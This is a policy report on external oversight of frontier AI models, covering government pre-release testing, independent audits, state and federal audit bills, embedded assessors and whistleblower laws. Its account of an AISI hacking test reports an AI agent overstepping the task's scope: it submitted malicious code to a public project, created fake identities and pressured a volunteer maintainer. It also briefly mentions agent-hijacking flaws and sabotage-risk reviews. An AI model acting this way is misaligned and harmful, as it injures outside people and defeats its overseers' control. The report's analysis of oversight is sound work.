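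Testing a nearly finished model is a sensible way to learn what customers will get, because an early version may behave differently. But AISI warned in its letter that labs increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release. A review in the last month before launch comes after most of that use, and if a lab never plans to sell a model, there is no launch date to trigger a review.

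### The United Kingdom and the European Union

AISI also tests models by agreement with their developers. Leading labs pledged access in 2023, and by June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had let it test models before release. In late 2024, AISI and its US counterpart published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Access can still vary by model. Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its September 2026 launch, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, but AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

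The EU's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model without an agreement with its provider. Article 92 of the AI Act allows this if the documents the Office has demanded do not settle whether the provider complies with the Act, or if the Office is investigating serious risks across the Union, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Office can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint outside experts to do the testing. Providers that refuse can face fines. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that these powers apply wherever the company has its headquarters and include restricting a model's access to the EU market.

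Under Article 92, the Office must decide that a model needs testing and give its reasons before it tests it, and developers do not have to submit each new model. The Office's tests are therefore likely to be rarer and more adversarial than AISI's.

### What recent government tests found

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is one of the fuller published accounts of such a test. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. AISI tested it on "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and on simulated attacks that required many steps. The model continued a trend of improvement on the capture-the-flag challenges and did significantly better than its predecessors on the simulated attacks.

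AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary on a security blog, describes two limits of AISI's test. AISI let the model process up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text), and its results were still improving at that point, so an attacker with a larger budget might achieve more. The simulated networks also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the model might achieve less against a well-protected company. These limits bias the result in opposite directions, and readers cannot tell from the published scores which matters more.

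*US to evaluate upcoming models* describes how CAISI compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models. CAISI used nine public benchmarks in fields such as cybersecurity, coding and mathematics, and PortBench, an internal test of moving software tools from one programming language to another. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a government can examine them in any way it likes without asking the company. Because most of the tests are public, the comparison is easy to repeat, but a developer could also have trained its model on the questions.

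AISI's July 2026 hacking test went wrong when Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people. AISI ran seven models on the same challenge, 122 times in all. It gave them internet access and switched off key cyber safeguards, to approximate the tools a real attacker would have. AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the task, in ten runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. According to IT Brief UK, one agent submitted malicious code to a public software project, created fake identities to get it approved and pressured a volunteer who maintained the project. The volunteer rejected the code.

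These results all came from a single challenge, so the rates are weak evidence of how the models behave on other tasks. But nine bad runs out of 43 were enough to show that Mythos 5 was capable of such conduct. They also showed that AISI had let its test reach people outside it. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert and suspended its riskiest hacking tests. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume, with tighter control of internet access and live monitoring.

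### Whether the tests changed anything before release

None of these three results clearly led a developer to change a model before release. Anthropic had announced its restrictions on Mythos Preview before AISI published its findings, DeepSeek V4 Pro was already public, and Mythos 5 had launched the month before AISI's July test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic responded to the July test by tightening containment and monitoring in its security testing and pausing some external tests. In Anthropic's own later simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the figures do not predict real-world behaviour.

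An earlier test worked well. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, combined with another attack, let an outsider take control of the agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Although the product was already on sale, the flaws were specific and quick to fix, and the company had every reason to fix them. A finding that a model is too dangerous to sell would be a much harder test of the arrangement.

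In June 2026, officials restricted two releases without publishing test results to support the decisions. OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited group the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The government also temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5, a step the Brennan Center called chaotic. Outsiders had little way to tell whether a government test had prompted either decision, or whether the results justified it.

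### The case for state testing

Governments know things that companies do not. To judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon is correct, a tester needs to know how to build one, and that knowledge is classified. An intelligence agency also knows which hacking techniques hostile states already use, so it can tell whether a model adds anything to them. It can keep its test questions secret so that developers cannot train models to pass.

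Government testers' pay also does not depend on the developer or on the launch going ahead, whereas a private evaluator that delivers unwelcome results may lose access, income or both. A government owes its findings to the public in a way that a contractor does not, though this argument is strong only when the findings are published.

In the United States, government testers have largely stopped publishing their results. In June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the executive order into effect, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Budd raised the matter with the White House in a letter released by his office (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In November the centre was still not publishing. Some details of a hacking test should stay secret, but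 a government can publish its conclusion, its confidence in it and the kind of access it had without revealing how to carry out an attack. If it publishes nothing, the public has to trust the government's account of a model as well as the company's.

### Objections, and some answers

The teams are small. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its powers took effect. CAISI receives $10 million a year, which AP puts at about an eighth of AISI's budget. According to Haven, leading researchers in industry could already earn close to $1 million a year in 2024. At that salary, CAISI's entire budget would cover about ten of them, with nothing left for computing. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

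More money would help government testing bodies. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money. A lab with a safe model benefits from a test that people believe, though lobbying for its own examiner may look suspicious. Governments can also share the work. AISI gave its US counterpart test results in 2024, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, is now offering AISI's expertise to other countries.

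Most people who can test a frontier model have worked for a developer, so hiring them gives the government expertise but also raises concerns about their ties to industry. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, became CAISI's director and lost the job after four days. White House officials were reportedly worried about his connection to Anthropic, though he had given up shares in the company to take the post, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The next director, Chris Fall, left within months, and the head of CAISI's parent agency has been filling in.

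The administration has since moved to have three of the centre's senior officials report to two White House advisers, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the change to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, and some observers told AP that it could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry. A government at odds with one company could also make that company's results look worse. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants the work in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Requiring reports to be published on a fixed date would also help, because officials could not then suppress one without visibly breaking the rule.

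The US and UK programmes still depend on developers' goodwill for access. A tester that could lose access may hesitate to publish embarrassing findings, although AISI did publish the results of its July test. Europe instead relies on a legal right to test. Stuart Harvey of the data company Datactics argues in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the British government should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. But developers who are legally required to give access may cooperate only grudgingly, providing the interface testers asked for but none of the informal help that makes it useful.

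Hatheway's main complaint is that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. The US order rules out a licence, but the events of June showed that the government can restrict a model by other means. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Thierer and Hatheway want opposite things from the government, but both have reason to object to this arrangement. Neither companies nor the public can know in advance which test results would delay or stop a launch. If officials published the threshold and the result, companies could prepare for the test and courts could review a decision to block a model.

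## Audits by independent outsiders

A government with too few experts of its own can require AI companies to hire private examiners, much as it requires large companies to hire accountants. Few investors see a company's books, but they can rely on an accountant who has examined them. Similarly, an AI auditor sees confidential material and publishes a conclusion that other people can use. However, the word "audit" refers to three different jobs, and a company can pass one kind of audit while failing another.

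### Testing, compliance and adequacy

Suppose a lab commits in its safety framework to test before each release whether the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and to add stronger filters if more than 20% of the model's answers are useful. An outsider who tests the model asks it for this guidance and might find that 15% of its answers are useful. An outsider who checks compliance looks for dated records showing that staff ran the test before the release and scored it as the framework requires. An outsider who judges adequacy asks whether 20% is a sensible limit and whether the framework overlooks other dangers.

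A lawyer or accountant could do much of a compliance audit, because it mostly involves checking the company's records against the framework. Testing the model requires biologists and engineers. An adequacy assessment requires all of these skills, plus a view on how much risk the public should bear.

In the February 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a compliance auditor, unlike the Midas Project, could have found out how OpenAI's staff had interpreted the ambiguous clause before the release. But even a finding in OpenAI's favour would not have shown that the model was safe to release without the disputed safeguards.

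Most outside work at frontier labs has been testing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that assessors seldom confirm specific claims, partly because the companies' claims are too vague. They knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier lab's safety culture.

### What an auditor would need to see

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusion. The cost figures are rough estimates.

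| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; its reasoning; an overview of its safeguards; a few key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the models' inner workings; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions, computing use and past incidents; staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
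| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; major decisions as they happen; internal messages about safety | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

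At level 1, auditors mostly take the company's word for anything they cannot test through the interface. They might report that they found no evidence after three weeks that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, they rerun some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one the company sells.

Level 3 relies on "compute accounting", or tracking what a company's chips were used for. If the records account for only 90% of the computing used in a year, the rest could include a training run that the auditors didn't know about. At Level 4, auditors assume that the company is actively trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues envision this level for uses such as an agreement between the United States and China, in which neither side would accept the other's word.

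In January 2026 they considered level 1 the best that current practice achieved and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI. They wanted the leading companies to reach level 2 soon, and thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. Some of them work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work from these recommendations, although authorship does not imply that a person or their employer endorses every claim.

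An audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. An auditor might clear a public chatbot while the lab's engineers use a more capable version with fewer restrictions. Another might find that the customer interface is secure without examining the servers that store the model's weights. A company can also change a filter or give the model a new tool the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when one of them changes.

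### Audit rules in three states

#### Illinois

A large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the law that covers frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and truthful statements. Because this is a compliance audit, a developer with lax thresholds could pass it.

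The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the law does not mention interviews or access to computer systems. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking.

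The audit report must explain any material departure from the law, assess the developer's internal controls in detail and list the auditors' conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

The statute gives officials only the redacted version of the reports, even when they ask for more, although National Law Review tells businesses that the state will get the full reports. In routine supervision, the company therefore decides which passages the regulator reads. The statute also exempts any unredacted report "in the possession of" the state from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some by other means, perhaps in an investigation.

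#### California

California regulates AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. Under AB 1405, anyone who offers or conducts a "covered" AI audit in the state must be registered from 1 January 2029, according to an analysis on Mondaq. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. That would probably include a check that a lab followed its SB 53 framework, but might not include a test of whether a model can write malicious code.

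Registered auditors may not review their own earlier work or take a job if an interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not staff an audit with anyone who was materially responsible for its subject at the client within the past 12 months. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

SB 813 adds a voluntary status above registration, called independent verification organization (IVO). Applicants must show that they know how to assess AI risks and choose suitable methods. IVOs report every year on their methods, governance and relevant funding. The state must let companies reuse suitable earlier audits, such as those under the international AI management standard ISO 42001. This saves money, but an audit of general management may reveal little about whether a model could help build a weapon.

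Governor Newsom's executive order of 18 September moved some deadlines up by about a year. The state must now publish its IVO criteria by 1 May 2027. The register should also open in 2027, though Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline. Newsom also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on stationing IVOs inside frontier labs, having them verify companies' frameworks and reports, and creating a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models.

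#### New York

Published accounts disagree on whether New York requires audits, possibly because the bill changed. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the bill originally required large developers to hire outside auditors and report to the Attorney General each year, but the final version does not. The amended text from the New York State Senate requires large developers to describe their use of outside assessors, as California does, but does not require them to hire an auditor. Davis Wright Tremaine reads the law the same way.

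Two matching bills would restore the audit. Senator Gounardes introduced one in the New York State Senate (2026) on 15 May, and the New York State Assembly (2026) received the other on 29 July. They would require a yearly report on whether a large developer followed its framework, where the framework is too unclear to check, whether the developer's redactions were lawful, and whether its public statements conflict with the auditor's findings.

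The auditor would publish the summary, and officials could inspect the full report. From 2029, developers could hire only auditors accredited by the state. Unlike an Illinois audit, this audit would directly address the problem of companies keeping their promises vague to avoid breaking them.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would change the most of any bill. It would create a federal system of audits and override much of the states' work. The bill divides developers into three tiers. Developers in every tier have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

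| Tier | Threshold over the preceding 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None beyond the computing threshold | Transparency reports; incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Safety framework; yearly compliance audit; registration |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

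The compliance audit closely follows the Illinois one, but the auditor would also have a right to timely access to personnel and systems. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could no longer choose all its own terms. Developers would also have to report theft of model weights or loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt.

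#### Licensed verifiers

The IVO would assess whether a very large developer's framework, governance, monitoring and precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessment would cover internal use as well as released models.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says verifiers would have access to unredacted materials "at any time". The bill itself requires "timely access upon request" to whatever is reasonably necessary, which leaves more room for dispute over what counts as timely. The verifier would have to disclose any significant limits on its access.

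At least every six months, the IVO would send its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. The company would have 14 days to describe how it would correct any faults, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether those corrections were enough. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to report this within seven days. The public would get a redacted copy, and officials could see the full report and challenge excessive redactions.

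The Under Secretary would license independent verification organisations (IVOs) and could order extra assessments to reproduce earlier findings. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to lack acceptable precautions, unless it had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it.

#### Emergency orders

If an IVO found that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

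Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through these powers. They could not have used that ground to justify the informal restrictions of June 2026, although they might have cited another. A company could get a hearing before the department, but no court could review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional claims. The trigger is also loosely defined. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending" one, and the underlying risk need only be foreseeable and material.

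#### The override of state laws

The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. A state might argue that duties already in force are not "new". States could still apply general laws, protect minors and regulate how people use AI. Their attorneys general could choose to receive federal reports and sue over violations.

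The states would give up their own rules in exchange for adequacy assessments, which none of them requires. But the override of state rules appears to take effect on enactment, while the federal duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later. Unless Congress fixes this, companies could spend a year bound by neither the state rules nor those federal duties.

#### Support and status

King argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that licensing verifiers is more flexible than writing technical standards into law, because methods can change as the models do. Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, calls the bill the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification. Fathom's staff claimed credit for the idea in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, so they have an interest in its success.

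LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July, and that the House referred it to two committees the same day. No later action had appeared by early September. Lawmakers were still revising the bill in November, and it was not law in early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill has not passed by then, the sponsors would have to start again with a new one.

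### Assessors inside the labs

Two companies have given outsiders access without being legally required to. An embedded assessor has ongoing access to a lab, much like an employee's, and so can follow a decision as staff make it instead of reconstructing it from records a year later.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees such access. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Unlike those examiners, whom a bank cannot send away, the METR employees are at Anthropic by agreement. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

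OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies models' inner workings. Each assessor has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Even a short delay matters if a warning then appears only after the model has launched. A narrow scope can matter more, since an assessor looking for deception in a model may never learn that the security team ignored an alert.

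Both programmes were only weeks old in early December, so there was little published work to judge them by. METR's earlier work suggests what they could add. Brundage and colleagues describe how METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, using evidence about the models and their safeguards. In another case, METR read an unredacted safety document and could then comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. Illinois could require its auditors to do the same with little added burden.

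METR's November estimate of how much an unreleased model sped up Anthropic's research is also the sort of finding the public needs from an outsider, because it was so close to the company's own threshold.

### Whether a paid auditor will be honest

In nearly all these schemes, the company chooses its auditor and pays it. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee for this year's audit does not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues warn of "rubber stamping", and add that an evaluator can depend on a lab for access to future models as well as for money. METR relies mainly on donations, but it could still lose its access to a lab.

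The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. For the others, chosen at random, the researchers changed several things together:

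- they assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- a common pool paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- independent technicians measured pollution again at a random sample of plants;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives rather than from hiring more honest people.

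No AI scheme has copied random assignment or the common pool.

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can check the work again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Nobody; assignment is random | A common pool | Independent technicians, at random |
| Illinois audit | The developer | The developer, whatever the result | No provision for repeat audits |
| California IVO | The developer, if it wants one | The developer | The state can withdraw the IVO's status |
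| New York bills | The developer; from 2029, only from accredited firms | The developer, whatever the result | Officials can inspect the full report |
| FRONTIER Act compliance audit | The developer | The developer, whatever the result | No provision for repeat audits |
| FRONTIER Act IVO | The developer, from licensed firms | Presumably the developer, under federal rules on funding | The Under Secretary can order a repeat |

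The six companies in the White House Accord, which are due to hire auditors by 31 December, will also choose their own.

The FRONTIER Act's repeat assessments come closest to Gujarat's second measurements. They would work best if officials ordered them at random, since an auditor who expects checks only after a scandal has little to fear the rest of the time. Illinois could not easily add them while its officials see only redacted reports. A common pool of audit fees would be easier to create. Once New York's law takes effect in January 2027, the state will charge large developers a share of the cost of running its AI office, and it could collect audit fees in the same way. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could also pay auditors, because an insurer loses money if an auditor understates a risk.

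The comparison with Gujarat has limits. The experiment tested a package of changes, so it does not show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Two people may read the same AI safety framework differently, whereas a technician can measure smoke again and compare it with a fixed number. AI evaluators also work in a small field under close press attention, so a careless report could harm them more than it would an obscure pollution auditor. These are reasons to expect a smaller effect, but AI auditors may still give in to the pressures that led auditors in Gujarat to mislead the regulator about half the plants it oversaw.

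Accounting rules sometimes treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence when it supplies more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. A firm that audited only the six Accord signatories, for equal fees, would get 16.7% of its fees from each, above both limits. It would need seven equal clients to get below 15% and eleven to get below 10%. Few companies train frontier models, so auditors would need other kinds of clients or a higher limit.

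### Other objections to audits

#### There is no agreed standard

Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet produced accepted criteria for frontier AI that are detailed enough. An auditor could comply with the law's wording by using a checklist that misses the main dangers.

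The objection is weaker against compliance audits, because the developer's own framework supplies the standard. Auditors can check whether a committee approved a release without agreeing on how to measure deception. Evaluators have also begun to write shared rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce and others founded in December 2025, has published its first standard, AEF-1, on matters such as access, independence and conflicts of interest. The FRONTIER Act would let each IVO propose its own methods for official approval. IVOs could then experiment with different methods, but companies might favour the verifier with the easiest test unless the Under Secretary refused to license that verifier.

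#### The judgements are subjective

TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, objects that such audits depend on subjective judgements. This matters for the FRONTIER Act's test of adequacy, which weighs benefits against risk. Suppose two competent verifiers agree that a failure could kill a million people, but one puts the chance at 1 in 10,000, or 100 expected deaths, and the other at 1 in 100, or 10,000 expected deaths. They could reach opposite conclusions, and no method now available would show which estimate was right.

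Financial auditors also make judgements, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and investors still find their work useful. The better response to subjectivity is to make verifiers publish their assumptions, so readers can see where they disagree. Subjectivity is also a reason to separate findings that a company broke its own rules from opinions that those rules are too weak. A court can fine a company much more confidently for breaking its rules than for disagreeing about an uncertain danger.

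#### There are too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on frontier-AI safety evaluation, including those in government. They estimate that METR has 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. Strict independence rules leave even fewer people eligible, because many experts used to work for a lab or own shares in one.

Yearly audits of the largest companies still look manageable. If each took ten people four months, ten audits would take 400 months of work, or about 33 people for a year. Accounting and law firms could supply some of these people. Continuous monitoring at level 3 would take far more, and Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors could not currently meet universal demand for the higher levels. They suggest letting recent lab employees work on narrow technical questions under a lead auditor with no shares in the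 company. California's 12-month rule similarly bars people from auditing what they were recently responsible for, but doesn't ban all former lab employees.

#### Evaluators have an ideology

Trump administration officials distrusted many evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism. An evaluator who believes that AI may destroy humanity could read ambiguous evidence as alarming, while one who owns shares in a lab could read it as reassuring. The FRONTIER Act's independence rules concern ties to the AI industry and would do little about bias that comes from beliefs about AI risk, although verifiers would have to report their funding sources.

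Excluding people for their opinions would remove much of the available expertise and give the government a say in which conclusions auditors may reach. Judging auditors by their work would be fairer. If an evaluator publishes its method and another can repeat the test, readers do not need to know what either thinks about the future of humanity. Adequacy assessments are harder to check this way, which is a good reason to license verifiers with varied views and assign them at random.

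#### Companies will use audits as a legal shield

Under SB 813, if someone sues a company over harm from an AI model, an audit done under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's analysis suggests that courts may count an audit in the company's favour. A company might then buy the most lenient audit it could find and show it to the jury. But an audit can also help the victim, because if the report listed a serious fault and the company didn't fix it, the company would find it hard to claim it didn't know.

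The FRONTIER Act would instead shield a licensed IVO from liability for a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. An earlier draft from June 2026 also included a liability shield, according to IAPP's *A View From DC*. Without some protection, few firms would accept a fee of perhaps $1 million to examine a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage. But solving that problem doesn't require complete immunity from negligence claims. Congress could instead cap the damages a negligent verifier must pay, so that victims could still sue and verifiers would still have a financial reason to be thorough.

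## Employees who report wrongdoing

A yearly audit relies mostly on a company's records, and auditors can only pursue what they know about or suspect. Employees see more than auditors do. An engineer may know that a test never ran because the launch moved up a week, and a researcher may have heard a manager tell the safety team to stop objecting. Staff also work with unreleased models and know which colleagues have unwritten doubts about a published result. In 2025 the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited the opacity of AI models and the lack of regulatory oversight as reasons to protect experts who come forward.

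Employees also see only part of a developer's work. Someone who finds no record of a test may not know that another team ran it. Employees' reports are therefore most useful as leads that help investigators decide which records to request and whom to question.

### Whistleblowing, leaking and resigning in public

Whistleblowing is when an insider discloses serious danger or wrongdoing to someone with the power to act on it. People often use the word for other things that the law treats differently.

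Suppose an engineer discovers that her lab released a model without running a test required by the lab's safety framework. If she tells her manager or uses a company hotline, she is raising a concern internally, which many laws protect as whistleblowing. If she tells the state's Attorney General, she is blowing the whistle externally. If she secretly sends the test schedule to a journalist, she is leaking. And if she quits and posts online that the lab is reckless, she has resigned publicly, perhaps without disclosing any fact that an official could check.

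### OpenAI's exit terms and the "Right to Warn" letter

Two kinds of contract can keep employees quiet. A confidentiality agreement forbids them to reveal company secrets, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, even if the criticism relies only on public facts.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement. It dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported them, and told former employees it would not enforce them. William Saunders, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, described the agreement at a Senate hearing that September, according to the San Francisco Public Press. He said that anyone who refused to sign would lose all their equity in the company, and that those who signed could not tell anyone about the agreement.

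In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough, because those focus on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The letter asked AI companies to make four promises:

- not to use contracts or retaliation to stop criticism about risk;
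- to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The companies made some progress on the letter's first two requests. In October 2024, OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns, which includes an anonymous hotline. The same month, Anthropic promised in its safety framework not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. But the sponsors of a federal bill complained in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) that AI companies' severance and confidentiality agreements still discouraged disclosures to the government. The letter's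 last request was the most far-reaching, and no US state's AI law grants it.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. Huamani (2026) reports that Coxon had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and said the companies were not developing AI responsibly. By the next day his post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

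Coxon left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested, and he told Axios that he therefore no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. Employees who leave early usually forfeit shares they have not yet earned, but OpenAI's old terms would have let it take shares that people had already earned if they refused to promise silence.

Coxon had not reported a specific wrong, though headlines called him a whistleblower. He told Axios that he had not himself seen Anthropic compromise on safety, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He objected to the whole race to build more powerful AI. His decision to leave before his equity vested is good evidence that he was sincere, but it gave officials no skipped test or false statement to investigate.

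The most informative result was a public reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He said that Coxon was correct and that the company did not have a plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Such a blunt admission would be unlikely in a transparency report. Anthropic seems to tolerate some open criticism, since a serving manager could say this in public, but a senior researcher with a strong reputation risks less than a new recruit.

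### What the laws protect

#### California

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such employees may report the developer if they have reasonable cause to believe that it has broken SB 53's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

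Large developers must also run an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. The company must give the person who reported monthly updates on its investigation. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. This makes it harder for directors to claim later that they were not told. However, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that a company could often work out who reported, especially if few people are eligible to use the channel, and that the law does not expressly forbid the company from trying.

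An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, National Law Review notes, although only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53's other duties. The employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. Suppose a lab dismisses a researcher three weeks after she reports a false statement, citing poor performance. If it criticised her work only after the report, it will struggle to meet that standard. A court can also issue an order to protect the employee while the case continues, and can make the company pay her legal fees if she wins.

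Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of any law to a government agency or a suitable person in the company. SB 53 set new rules for AI companies, so the older law now also protects employees who report suspected violations of those rules. For example, an engineer outside the safety team can now report that her employer misled the public about its framework.

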